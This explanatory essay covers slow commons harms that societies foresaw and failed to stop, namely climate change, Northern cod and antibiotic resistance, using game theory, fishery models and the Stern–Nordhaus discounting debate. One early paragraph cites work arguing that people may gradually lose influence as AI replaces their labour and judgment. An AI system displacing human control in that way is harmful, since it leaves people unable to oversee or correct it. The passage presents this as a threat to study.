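# Slow, visible commons harms that societies foresaw and failed to stop

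## What a foreseen commons harm is, and three cases in outline

A foreseen commons harm is slow damage caused by many people using something they share, which public bodies measure and report as it grows. Global warming is the largest example. Two others are the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, in eastern Canada, and antimicrobial resistance, the evolved ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. In all three cases, scientists warned of the harm while there was still much to save, and governments acted late or only in part.

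Why they acted late is disputed, and the remedy depends on the answer. If the users of a shared resource are each waiting for others to make the sacrifice, they need an agreement that somebody enforces. If an industry with a lot to lose is blocking action, such an agreement will not help much, and others have to outvote the industry or buy it out. If nobody knows how many fish are left, better surveys have to come first.

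A foreseen commons harm is slow, its growth is on the public record, and it comes from many actors' use of something shared. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) describes "Slow Problems" as deterioration over decades, generations or even centuries, and includes climate change and antimicrobial resistance among them. It also cites a rule of thumb from David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that changes of less than about 2 to 3 per cent a year tend to escape public and political notice. Climate change falls below this rough threshold. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project) reports that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade and by 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before.

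Olson's category is wider than the one used here. It includes diabetes, which is slow and well measured but does not come from people drawing on a common stock. The category here also excludes an explosion at a chemical plant, which is not slow, and a poison known only to its manufacturer, which is not publicly measured.

Writers on AI cite such cases in response to the argument that a gradual harm leaves time to correct it, since these harms were gradual and societies still failed to stop them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people are likely to lose influence step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgment. It considers the objection that people would notice and coordinate, and answers "Not necessarily".

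### Knowing the cause, the size and the remedy

When people say a society foresaw a harm, they often mean only that it knew the cause. A society can know the cause without knowing how large the damage will be, and it can know both without having a remedy that works at a price people will pay.

Antibiotic resistance is one such harm. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, explained in 1945 how careless dosing would breed bacteria that survive the drug. The figure now in general use for the damage, 1.27 million deaths a year caused directly by resistance, comes from a 2022 *Lancet* study (Fletcher, 2026, *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*).

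With cod, the gap was in knowing how many fish there were, a number scientists misjudged in the 1980s. Nobody doubted that fishing kills fish, and the remedy, catching fewer, was already available. Counting cod is still hard. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026), in *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026*, estimates the spawning stock, the weight of fish old enough to breed, at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95 per cent interval from 423,000 to 696,000. The department's scientists could get a stable estimate only by leaving out the tagging data since 2020, because tags, surveys and reported catches conflicted.

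The cause of climate change was known by 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide, but a cheap substitute for fossil fuel came more than a century later. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, an option that no government had in 1990. The charge that a society knew and did nothing is therefore strongest for cod in the last years before the closure, when the remedy was available and only the numbers were in doubt. It is weaker for the early decades of climate policy, though even then governments could have paid for research and energy efficiency.

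### What people share, and how they come to overuse it

A block of flats with one hot-water tank illustrates the basic terms. The hot water is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep any tenant from using it, and each shower leaves less for the others. The light on the stairs is a public good because it is also hard to keep anyone from using it, but one tenant's use leaves no less for the others. If one tenant's forty-minute shower leaves a neighbour with cold water, the cold water is an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it. A tenant is free riding if they rely on the others to keep their showers short and pay for the light bulbs but do neither themselves.

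Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, credit the economist Mancur Olson with pointing out in 1965 that free riding also affects groups that organise for political ends. The tenants may all want a rule about showers, but someone has to spend an evening drafting it and calling the meeting, and those who stay at home benefit from the rule too. Free riding can therefore occur both in the use of a shared resource and in the campaign to limit that use.

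None of these labels is permanent. Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, stresses that a good's type depends on the technology and institutions around it. If every flat has a meter and a shut-off valve, the hot water becomes something close to a private good. Canada gained similar control over the cod in 1977, when it extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles and could keep foreign fleets off most of the stock. Before that, the fishery had been close to open access, a condition in which anyone may use a resource and nobody can limit the total. Prescriptions also restrict access to antibiotics where the law requires them and pharmacists comply.

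The atmosphere fits two of the descriptions. A stable climate is a public good, since one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's. The room left for carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C is a common-pool resource. The Global Carbon Project estimates it at 150 billion tonnes, which would last about three and a half years at the 2026 emissions rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year.

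### Two games, and what information can change in them

Suppose two boats share a bay, and each skipper can hold back or fish hard. If both hold back, each earns 3. A skipper who fishes hard earns an extra 4, but the resulting loss of breeding fish lowers each boat's earnings by 3. In the table, boat A's result comes first in each pair.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
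| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fishes hard** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by fishing hard whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. By fishing hard, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B fishes hard. A gains one point either way, so knowing B's choice in advance wouldn't change A's.

More accurate information about the damage does not help much either. If biologists find that the loss is 3.5 per boat rather than 3, each boat's result when both fish hard drops from 1 to 0, but fishing hard still leaves A half a point better off than holding back. Information alone changes A's choice only if A learns that its own share of the loss is larger than its gain of 4. Two boats in a small bay might well learn that, but one car owner among a billion will not, because nearly all the damage from one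 car falls on other people.

If the buyers in port refuse to pay full price to a boat that fishes hard while the other holds back, that boat earns 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fishes hard** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has become a stag hunt, named after an old story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Holding back is now A's best choice only if B does too, so A's decision depends on what A expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. On average, A gets 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from fishing hard. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half.

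Here information can be enough, without fines or inspectors. If A sees B's landing records or hears a promise that A believes, *p* may rise above the threshold. A rumour that B is cheating can just as easily lower it below the threshold again.

Experiments suggest that talk has more effect than the first table implies. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) reports that isolated, anonymous players in the laboratory overharvest a common-pool resource, but that they take less and jointly earn more once they can talk to each other, even though their promises aren't binding. Game theory had predicted that talk would make no difference. People who have spoken to each other may mind breaking their word, which would lower the reward for fishing hard and turn the first table into something like the second. It is unclear how far this result applies to nearly two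 hundred governments.

Both games also leave out the common situation in which some people do not gain when everyone holds back. The owner of a coal mine, for example, does not gain when the world stops burning coal. Political scientists call the resulting struggle distributive conflict, and it can block a policy even when nobody is free riding.

### Climate, cod and antibiotics

| | First authoritative warning | First binding measure | State today |
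|---|---|---|---|
| **Climate change** | 1965: science advisers to the US president, on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | International: Kyoto Protocol, adopted 1997, in force 2005, with limits for industrialised countries only | Total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, the highest of any year |
| **Northern cod** | 1986: biologists working for inshore fishers; 1989: the government's own scientists | Catch limits from 1973, at first far above what fleets caught; closure of the commercial fishery in 1992 | Open again since 2024; spawning stock of about 542,000 tonnes |
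| **Antimicrobial resistance** | 1945: Alexander Fleming | National rules only, such as Britain's law of 1947 that put penicillin on prescription; no binding worldwide limit | About 1.27 million deaths a year as a direct result |

Climate change comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, which adds carbon dioxide to the air faster than land and sea take it up. The Global Carbon Project projects that the concentration will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54 per cent above its pre-industrial level. Fossil fuel emissions fell by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but the conflict in Iran had pushed up the price of oil. Glen Peters, one of the project's researchers, warns that a one-year drop does not mean emissions have peaked unless structural change drives it. Emissions from deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use rose by more than fossil fuel emissions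 fell, so the total is the largest in history (Katz-Rosene 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*). Policy and cheap technology have slowed the growth of the harm but have not yet reversed it.

Northern cod once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock shrank through the 1970s, recovered somewhat in the 1980s and then collapsed within a few years, reaching its lowest point in 1995. Cod fits the group imperfectly because the overfishing was slow but the final collapse was fast, and because Fisheries and Oceans Canada links the wider collapse of the region's marine life to extreme cold as well as to overfishing. The fishery closed six years after the biologists' warning of 1986, a much shorter delay than in climate policy but still too long to prevent the collapse.

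The fishery reopened after thirty-two years. SeafoodSource, in *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*, gives the quota as 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The government now gives the stock a 70 per cent probability of being in its "Healthy Zone". Oceana Canada, in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), objects that the benchmarks have changed more than the stock has. It has a point, since the fisheries department itself concedes that lower benchmarks have improved the stock's status by more than its weight alone would justify. But the same assessment also shows that the spawning stock has grown by some 60 per cent in two years, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024. Dwan Street, the president of the fishers' union, told VOCM that the new quota keeps the harvest rate at 12 per cent and is "very sustainable" (*DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy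 Zone,’ Quotas Increased*, 2026).

Antimicrobial resistance spreads because every use of an antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. This uses up the drugs' power to cure. By 2023 one in six common bacterial infections was resistant to treatment, according to passages of the new global plan that the health-information forum HIFA reproduces in *World Health Assembly, 18–23 May 2026 (11) Global Action Plan* (2026). The World Health Organization's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) cites an estimate that resistance played a part in 4.71 million deaths in 2021.

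Governments adopted a global plan on antimicrobial resistance in 2015, and over 170 countries have since written their own. In 2024 governments also promised at the United Nations to cut related deaths by 10 per cent by 2030. WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) announced that member states had approved a successor to the global plan in May 2026, to run until 2036. But only about one national plan in ten has adequate funding, Fletcher reports from the draft agreement for a ministers' meeting in Abuja in December 2026. Fletcher also cites a study from August that found persistent overuse of antibiotics in 72 per cent of the countries and territories with data.

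## Free riding: why people who see the damage still cause it

A person who takes a little more from a shared resource keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the damage. The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) illustrated this in *The Tragedy of the Commons* with a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly everything it sells for, which Hardin writes as +1. The extra grazing harms everyone who uses the pasture, so his own share of the harm is "only a fraction of −1". Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

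In Hardin's figures, the damage an extra animal does to the group is no greater than what the animal earns. But the herdsman's decision doesn't change as the pasture gets worse. Like the skippers in the two-boat bay, herdsmen have a reason to stop only when their own share of the damage is larger than their gain. The damage from one animal has to exceed ten times what the animal is worth if there are ten herdsmen, and a hundred times if there are a hundred.

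Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner compares the cost of cleaning the waste with the factory's own small share of the harm, and discharges it untreated. (The essay's main subject was population growth, and it ended by calling for an end to the "freedom to breed".)

Hardin thought appeals to conscience would not work. People who respond to them fall behind those who don't, and suspect that everyone else thinks they are fools. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he meant ordinary measures such as taxes and parking meters.

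Hardin's essay has many critics. Karpoff (2021) calls it "conceptually flawed" and points out that economists had already analysed the commons as a problem of property rights, while Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited capacity. The resource economist Richard Bishop and a co-author objected that common property does not mean unrestricted access, and that institutions based on it have managed natural resources since prehistory. Hardin's pasture is a case of open access. Ostrom found in many places that users often do better when they can make rules and keep outsiders out.

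Someone still has to bring about the mutual agreement. The political scientist Beryl Crowe (1969) replied to Hardin that regulation tends to decay. A public outcry leads to a new agency, the public is reassured and goes quiet, and the organised users of the commons then get the agency to serve their own interests.

### Why agreeing on the goal is not enough

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the public stays silent. He argued that a large group will not necessarily act on a shared interest, even if every member is rational and they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Each member gets the benefit whether or not they contributed, and one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference. Social scientists had commonly assumed that a group would act on a shared interest much as a person acts on their own.

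Suppose a campaign costs €10,000 and would bring a group €1 million. In a group of fifty equal members, each gains €20,000, so any one of them would do better to pay for the whole campaign than to go without it. In a group of a thousand, each gains €1,000. Nobody will pay €10,000 for that, even though the group would gain a hundred times the cost. Olson's condition is that some member's fraction of the group's gain must be larger than *C*/*V*, the cost divided by the group's total gain. Here *C*/*V* is one hundredth, so someone will pay for the campaign if the group has fewer than a hundred equal members.

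Even the group of fifty will probably do too little. The sponsor stops spending when another euro would earn it less than a euro back, although the group as a whole may gain fifty times what the sponsor does. If the members differ in size, the largest pays most of the cost and the others free ride, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay for the whole benefit alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Groups in between may succeed, but only with some organisation. A latent group acts only if its members face individual rewards or penalties, which Olson called "selective incentives". For example, a farmers' association can sell its members cheap insurance and use the proceeds to lobby for all farmers. Governments can appeal to patriotism, but they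 still depend on compulsory taxes. Olson noted that no major state in modern history had supported itself through voluntary contributions.

This gives small groups an advantage in politics. A dozen companies that would each lose a great deal from a new rule can organise against it far more easily than the millions of people who would each gain a little. Warnings may also change less than one would hope, since even a member of a latent group who is fully convinced of a danger has no selfish reason to help prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the structure as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

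People do donate and volunteer in large numbers. Olson allowed for altruists but thought they were usually too few to matter in practice. That was an empirical assumption, and groups in laboratory experiments contribute more than it would suggest.

### A fishery in which everyone knows the numbers

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the profit left after paying for boats, fuel and crew, and after subtracting what the crew and the money could have earned elsewhere. Economists later built the Gordon–Schaefer model by combining Gordon's argument with a growth curve used by the biologist M. B. Schaefer.

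Let *N* be the weight of fish in the sea and *K* the largest stock the sea can support. In a year without fishing, the stock grows by

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *r* is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. Growth is slow when there are few fish left to breed and slow again when the sea is crowded. It is fastest when the stock is half of *K*.

The yearly catch is *qEN*. Here *E* is fishing effort, which can be counted in boats, and *q* is the fraction of the stock that one boat catches in a year. If a tonne of fish sells for *p* and a boat costs *c* a year to run, the fleet's profit is

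*pqEN* − *cE* = *E*(*pqN* − *c*).

Under open access, new boats join as long as *pqN* is larger than *c*, because each of them earns more than it costs. More boats mean fewer fish, and each boat's catch shrinks. Entry stops when *pqN* = *c*, which leaves a stock of

*N*₀ = *c*/(*pq*).

In this formula, the number of fish left depends only on the price of fish, the cost of a boat and how easy fish are to catch, not on the stock's growth rate or the size of the sea.

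Now suppose the whole fishery has a single owner, who keeps the stock steady by catching each year's growth and no more. A boat lands *qN* tonnes, so each tonne costs *c*/(*qN*) to catch, and it costs less when fish are plentiful. The owner's yearly profit is the margin on each tonne times the catch:

[*p* − *c*/(*qN*)] × *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) = *pr*(*N* − *N*₀)(1 − *N*/*K*).

The profit is zero when the stock is *N*₀ or *K* and follows a parabola in between, so it is highest halfway, at (*K* + *N*₀)/2. An owner who values future profits as highly as present ones will keep the stock at that level.

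Suppose a sea can support 1,000,000 tonnes, with *r* = 0.4 and *N*₀ = 200,000 tonnes, and open access attracts 1,000 boats.

| | Stock left in the sea | Yearly catch | Boats | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open access** | 200,000 tonnes | 64,000 tonnes | 1,000 | None |
| **Largest steady catch** | 500,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 625 | Value of 60,000 tonnes |
| **Sole owner** | 600,000 tonnes | 96,000 tonnes | 500 | Value of 64,000 tonnes |

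The owner lands 50% more fish than the open-access fleet, with half as many boats. The owner also leaves more fish in the sea than the largest sustainable catch would require, because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful.

Every skipper could know the figures in this table and still go fishing. With 500 boats at work, each lands 192 tonnes a year and has costs worth 64 tonnes, which leaves a profit of 128 tonnes. If one more boat joins, the stock eventually settles 800 tonnes lower and every boat's catch drops by about a quarter of a tonne. The newcomer makes a profit of nearly 128 tonnes. The other 500 boats together lose 128 tonnes, but each loses too little to notice.

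The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. The 901st boat still earns a profit worth 25 tonnes a year, but it reduces the other 900 boats' combined catch by 230 tonnes. If its skipper stays at home for the good of the fishery, another boat will come to take that profit. *Bioeconomic Models*, a chapter in a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), similarly explains that each fisher goes by their own average catch and ignores the losses to other users.

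The sole owner has no better information than the skippers, but bears all the losses from an extra boat. A government can create much the same incentive by charging each boat the value of 128 tonnes a year, which stops entry at 500 boats. This charge is an example of Hardin's mutual coercion, and good numbers are useful here because the government has to know how much to charge.

The decline can take a long time. In an FAO example, a fleet starts fishing an unfished stock of 3.5 million tonnes. Profit would be highest with 289 vessels, but open access eventually leads to 578. Because the stock takes years to shrink and boat owners respond to last season's profits, the fleet first overshoots to more than 630 vessels, and the fishery takes some 50 years to settle. For much of that time fishing is very profitable, and the argument for restraint depends on a forecast of decline.

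Real fisheries break several of the assumptions FAO lists for the model, including constant prices, constant technology and a stock that responds at once to fishing. Better gear is probably the most serious omission. If new equipment doubles *q* in the example above, *N*₀ falls to 100,000 tonnes and the fleet's yearly catch falls to 36,000, even though the equipment helps each boat. The model also implies that fishing never wipes out a stock, because boats stop fishing when it no longer pays. FAO cautions that this holds only if enough fish remain for the population to recover.

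### Treaties without anyone to enforce them

A national government can charge its fishing boats or limit their number. Governments that share an atmosphere have no authority above them to do this, so any agreement between them must be one its members want to keep. In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett analyzed such "self-enforcing" treaties, in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

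In a simplified version of Barrett's model, a hundred identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. A country acting alone would lose 3, so none does. If all of them cut, each would gain 195.

Three countries can form a stable treaty. When all three cut, each gets a benefit of 6 at a cost of 5, a gain of 1. If one leaves, the other two would each get a benefit of only 4 at the same cost, so they stop cutting too, and the country that left loses its gain. Their threat to stop is credible because stopping leaves them better off.

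A fourth country will not join, because it gets 6 outside the treaty without cutting and would get only 3 (8 minus 5) inside. A treaty of all hundred countries would collapse for the same reason. A country that leaves saves 5 and loses only 2, and its departure gives the others no reason to stop cutting. So the treaty has three members, who gain 1 each, and ninety-seven free riders, who gain 6 each, although every country would gain 195 if all hundred cut.

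If a cut costs 195 instead of 5, the smallest group that gains by cutting has 98 members, and nearly every country signs. But even a treaty of all hundred countries would leave each only 5 better off. Barrett found that a treaty of this kind attracts many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

Negotiators can also attract many members by asking less of each one. A country gains little by leaving a treaty with weak obligations, so a mild penalty is enough to keep it in. The other members can credibly threaten a mild penalty because imposing it does them little harm. A demanding treaty needs a harsh penalty. If that penalty is a return to polluting by all the other members, they would hurt themselves badly by imposing it and will probably forgive the defector instead. Agreements therefore tend to have either many members and weak obligations or few members and demanding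 ones.

The result depends on the penalties available. If members can refuse to trade with outsiders, and enough countries have already joined, a country does better by joining than by staying out, and the treaty works more like a stag hunt. The model also treats each country as one actor with one interest. Political scientists dispute whether free riding explains climate policy at all, given how much governments quarrel at home over who should pay.

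### Experiments with a danger threshold

In the fishery and the treaty model, damage rises steadily and no single actor's restraint is decisive. Some hazards may instead have a threshold beyond which the damage is sudden and severe. A threshold could make cooperation easier, because it gives the actors a definite target and any one contribution might decide whether they meet it.

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with what they called a collective-risk dilemma. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later repeat of the experiment, describes the design. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If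 it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing what they had left, depending on the version.

If everyone pays €2 a round, the fund reaches exactly €120 and each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player has €40 at risk, which is worth an average of €4 if the probability of loss is 90 per cent, €20 if it is 50 per cent and €36 if it is 10 per cent. Failure is therefore clearly a bad result for selfish players only in the highest-risk version. At 10 per cent, they do better on average by paying nothing.

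Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90 per cent, only about half reached it. The players knew the target and the risk, and before each round they saw what everyone had paid in the previous one. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, people contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups fell short by a small margin and so remained at risk. They likely fell short because each player hoped somebody else would make up the difference. This is a kind of free riding, though in this game it is risky for the free rider too.

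*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a game experiment from 2020, found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Players inclined to cooperate kept cooperating for longer after their group had fallen behind on its investments, but genuine free riders did not change their behaviour.

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg modified the game in 2012 by making the threshold uncertain. Groups of ten could avoid a loss by contributing enough tokens. Before contributing, players could announce nonbinding targets and pledges. Some groups knew they needed 150 tokens, while others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The experiment also varied whether players knew how large the loss would be.

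Groups that knew the threshold mostly reached it, and knowing the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Players still proposed ambitious targets for the group but contributed far too little to meet them.

Uncertainty about the threshold makes people less careful because it reduces what each person gains by contributing. Suppose that a token costs €1 and that each of ten players stands to lose €15 if the group contributes too little. If the threshold is 150 tokens and a player expects the others to contribute 149, buying one more saves that player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token in that range lowers the probability of the loss by only about one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the ten players together but only 15 cents to the player who buys the token, so the players face a prisoner's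 dilemma. With a known threshold, the game is closer to a stag hunt.

Information can therefore matter a great deal where a threshold exists, and much less in the Gordon–Schaefer fishery. But it has to be precise. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players cooperated only when the range of possible thresholds was narrow. A group told that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 is unlikely to act on the warning, even though it is true.

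### Whether people will pay to find the threshold

Someone has to pay for research that narrows the range. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled a population in which groups of eight need a certain number of contributors to avoid a possible loss. Contributing costs a tenth of what a member owns. Before deciding whether to contribute, members can also pay to learn the exact number needed. Over time, they copy the strategies of members who do better.

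If the threshold in the model is uncertain, with every value from zero to eight equally likely, one member's contribution decides the outcome in one case out of nine, whatever the others do. Contributing costs a tenth of the member's wealth, so it is worth it to the member only if the probability that failure would bring a loss is above 90 per cent.

When the information cost a hundredth of a member's wealth, groups that could buy it succeeded more often than groups that could not, at nearly every level of risk. When it cost a tenth, as much as contributing, they mostly did worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also proved that the information is never worth more to its buyer than one contribution. A person can always contribute without it, so the most it can save them is one wasted contribution.

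That limit applies to the value of information to the member who buys it. Its value to the group can be larger, because one informed member can coordinate the rest. When buyers in the model shared what they had learned, cooperation became established at lower levels of risk, but members could now free ride on information too. Where the risk was still too low for cooperation to take hold, buyers earned less than members who waited for someone else to buy, but at higher risk buyers earned more. On a network where information could travel further, groups generally succeeded more often, though fewer members bought it.

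This left them more exposed to false reports. Members who had paid for the information supplied true reports that competed with the false ones, so the fewer of them there were, the further the false reports spread. A false source at one of a network's best-connected points did up to three times as much damage as one placed at random. Groups recovered once the false sources were gone.

The members of this model follow simple rules, and their information removes all doubt, while fish surveys and climate studies always leave some. Experiments with people give some support to the model's main point. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite one by Xu and Stangenberg (2025), in which players could pay for an exact private signal about the threshold. Groups provided the shared benefit more often when players had this option, and more often still when the others could see who had bought the signal.

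## Discounting: why later damage weighs little in present decisions

Free riders ignore damage because most of it falls on other people. People also give less weight to damage that will come later, even if they will suffer it themselves. A company with a whole sea to itself has nobody to free-ride on, but it may still catch all the fish if it strongly prefers money now to money later. Governments usually express their preference for the present as a single percentage, the discount rate. In climate policy, the choice of rate can matter more than the size of the damage.

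### Present value and the Ramsey rule

At 3 per cent interest, £100 today becomes £103 in a year. By the same reasoning, as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains, £103 due in a year has a present value of £100. For an amount due in *t* years and a discount rate *r*,

present value = amount / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

Discounting compounds, so a small difference in the discount rate makes a very large difference to the present value of damage a century away. Suppose climate change will cause a trillion dollars of damage 100 years from now.

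| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249 billion |
| 2% | $138 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion |
| 4.3% | $15 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion |

A government that accepts a given rate should pay no more now to prevent the damage than the amount in the right-hand column. Two governments could agree on the science and still differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they use different rates. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* points out that over longer periods even a low rate reduces the present value of damage to almost nothing. At 1.4 per cent, a trillion dollars of damage in a thousand years is worth less than a million today.

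Economists often build the rate from a formula that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

The first term, *ρ*, is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. If *ρ* is 1.5 per cent a year, an illness in a hundred years counts less than a quarter as much as the same illness today.

The second term, *ηg*, marks down future money because the people who receive it will probably be richer and need it less, not because people are impatient. Here *g* is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2.

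### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, which called for strong and early cuts in emissions. Its discount rate of 1.4 per cent came from a *ρ* of 0.1 per cent, an *η* of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent. Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their wellbeing for less, and that the only reason for a positive *ρ* was that future people might not exist. He allowed for a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, which adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

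In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, the American economist William Nordhaus (2006) replied that the Review's recommendations depended "decisively" on a near-zero discount rate and would not hold at a rate in line with financial markets. His 2007 climate model used a *ρ* of 1.5 per cent and an *η* of 2, which give a discount rate of 4.3 per cent if consumption grows by 1.4 per cent a year.

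Discounted at 4.3 per cent, the trillion dollars of damage is worth about a seventeenth of its value at 1.4 per cent. Pure time preference accounts for a factor of about four, and *η* accounts for almost all of the remaining factor of about four. Someone who shared Stern's view that all generations count equally, but took *η* and *g* from Nordhaus, would discount at 2.9 per cent and value the damage at $57 billion.

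So the dispute is also about how much an extra dollar matters to the rich and to the poor. If *η* is 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. A government that believed this would send far more money to poor countries than any government does now.

Nordhaus's case was largely empirical. Market returns show what people require before they give up consumption today, and what the money could earn elsewhere. If a government invests $100 billion at 4.3 per cent, it has $6.7 trillion in a hundred years. If it instead spends the money on preventing a trillion dollars of damage, later generations end up with much less.

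In a passage reproduced in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, Nordhaus also imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate system that would cost the world 0.01 per cent of its output every year for ever, starting in 2200. By Stern's method, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion today, or 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, to remove it. Nordhaus called this "completely absurd". The sum is so large because the loss never ends and grows with the economy. That growth cancels the *ηg* in Stern's discount rate, so only the remaining 0.1 per cent a year reduces the present value of later losses.

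Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, answered that critics had paid too little attention to how large the damage might be and had overlooked problems with the information markets provide. Interest rates come from the decisions of living people, mostly about their own savings over a few decades, so people born in 2100 have no part in setting them. The investment argument also assumes that somebody will set the money aside for a century and give it to those who suffer the damage, but no government has such a fund.

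*Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (2007) considers a middle position, agent-relative ethics, in which people may legitimately care more about those close to them than about distant strangers. This view can justify some pure time preference, but it gives no reason to set the rate at 1.5 per cent.

Data can help assess Nordhaus's point about markets, but they cannot settle how much unborn people should count. In June 2026, British government bonds that protect the lender from inflation yielded about 2 per cent, which is nearer to Stern's rate than to 4.3 per cent. Shares have usually earned more, partly to compensate investors for risk. Whether a climate policy should have to match the return on shares depends on the economic conditions in which it does most good. If it does most good when the economy has done badly, it is closer to insurance, and people accept a low return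 on insurance.

### Whether later damage should weigh less

If consumption grows at Stern's 1.3 per cent a year, people in a hundred years will be 3.6 times as rich as people today. One can reasonably ask why the poorer generation should make sacrifices for the richer one, and this is the best argument for a substantial discount rate.

The argument depends on growth continuing despite the damage. If warming made consumption per person shrink by 1 per cent a year, Nordhaus's values for *ρ* and *η* would give a discount rate of minus 0.5 per cent, and preventing the trillion dollars of damage would be worth $1.65 trillion today. We can also infer little from average growth about a farmer in a country that stays poor.

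Future generations may be richer but still short of things they cannot buy. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) therefore support raising the value of ecosystem services, such as a wetland's protection against floods, in line with income. If incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year, the same service would count for 4.4 times as much after a century, which offsets much of the discounting.

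Uncertainty is a weaker reason for a high discount rate than it seems. Forecasts for 2126 will surely be wrong in many ways, but the discount rate is uncertain too. Suppose that 1.4 and 4.3 per cent are equally likely to be right. The two present values, $249 billion and $15 billion, average $132 billion. A single rate of about 2 per cent would give the same result, which is lower than the 2.85 per cent average of the two rates. Over longer periods the equivalent rate falls further towards 1.4 per cent, because the high-rate case adds almost nothing to the average.

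In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the economist Martin Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they usually admitted. He thought the small chance of a catastrophe was a better reason for action than Stern's rate.

If better technology will make a remedy much cheaper in twenty years, it can make sense to wait, whatever the discount rate. But solar panels became cheap partly because governments paid for them while they were expensive. Waiting also works only if the damage can still be undone later. For irreversible losses such as extinction, Freeman and Groom recommend replacing ordinary discounting with methods that value keeping a choice open.

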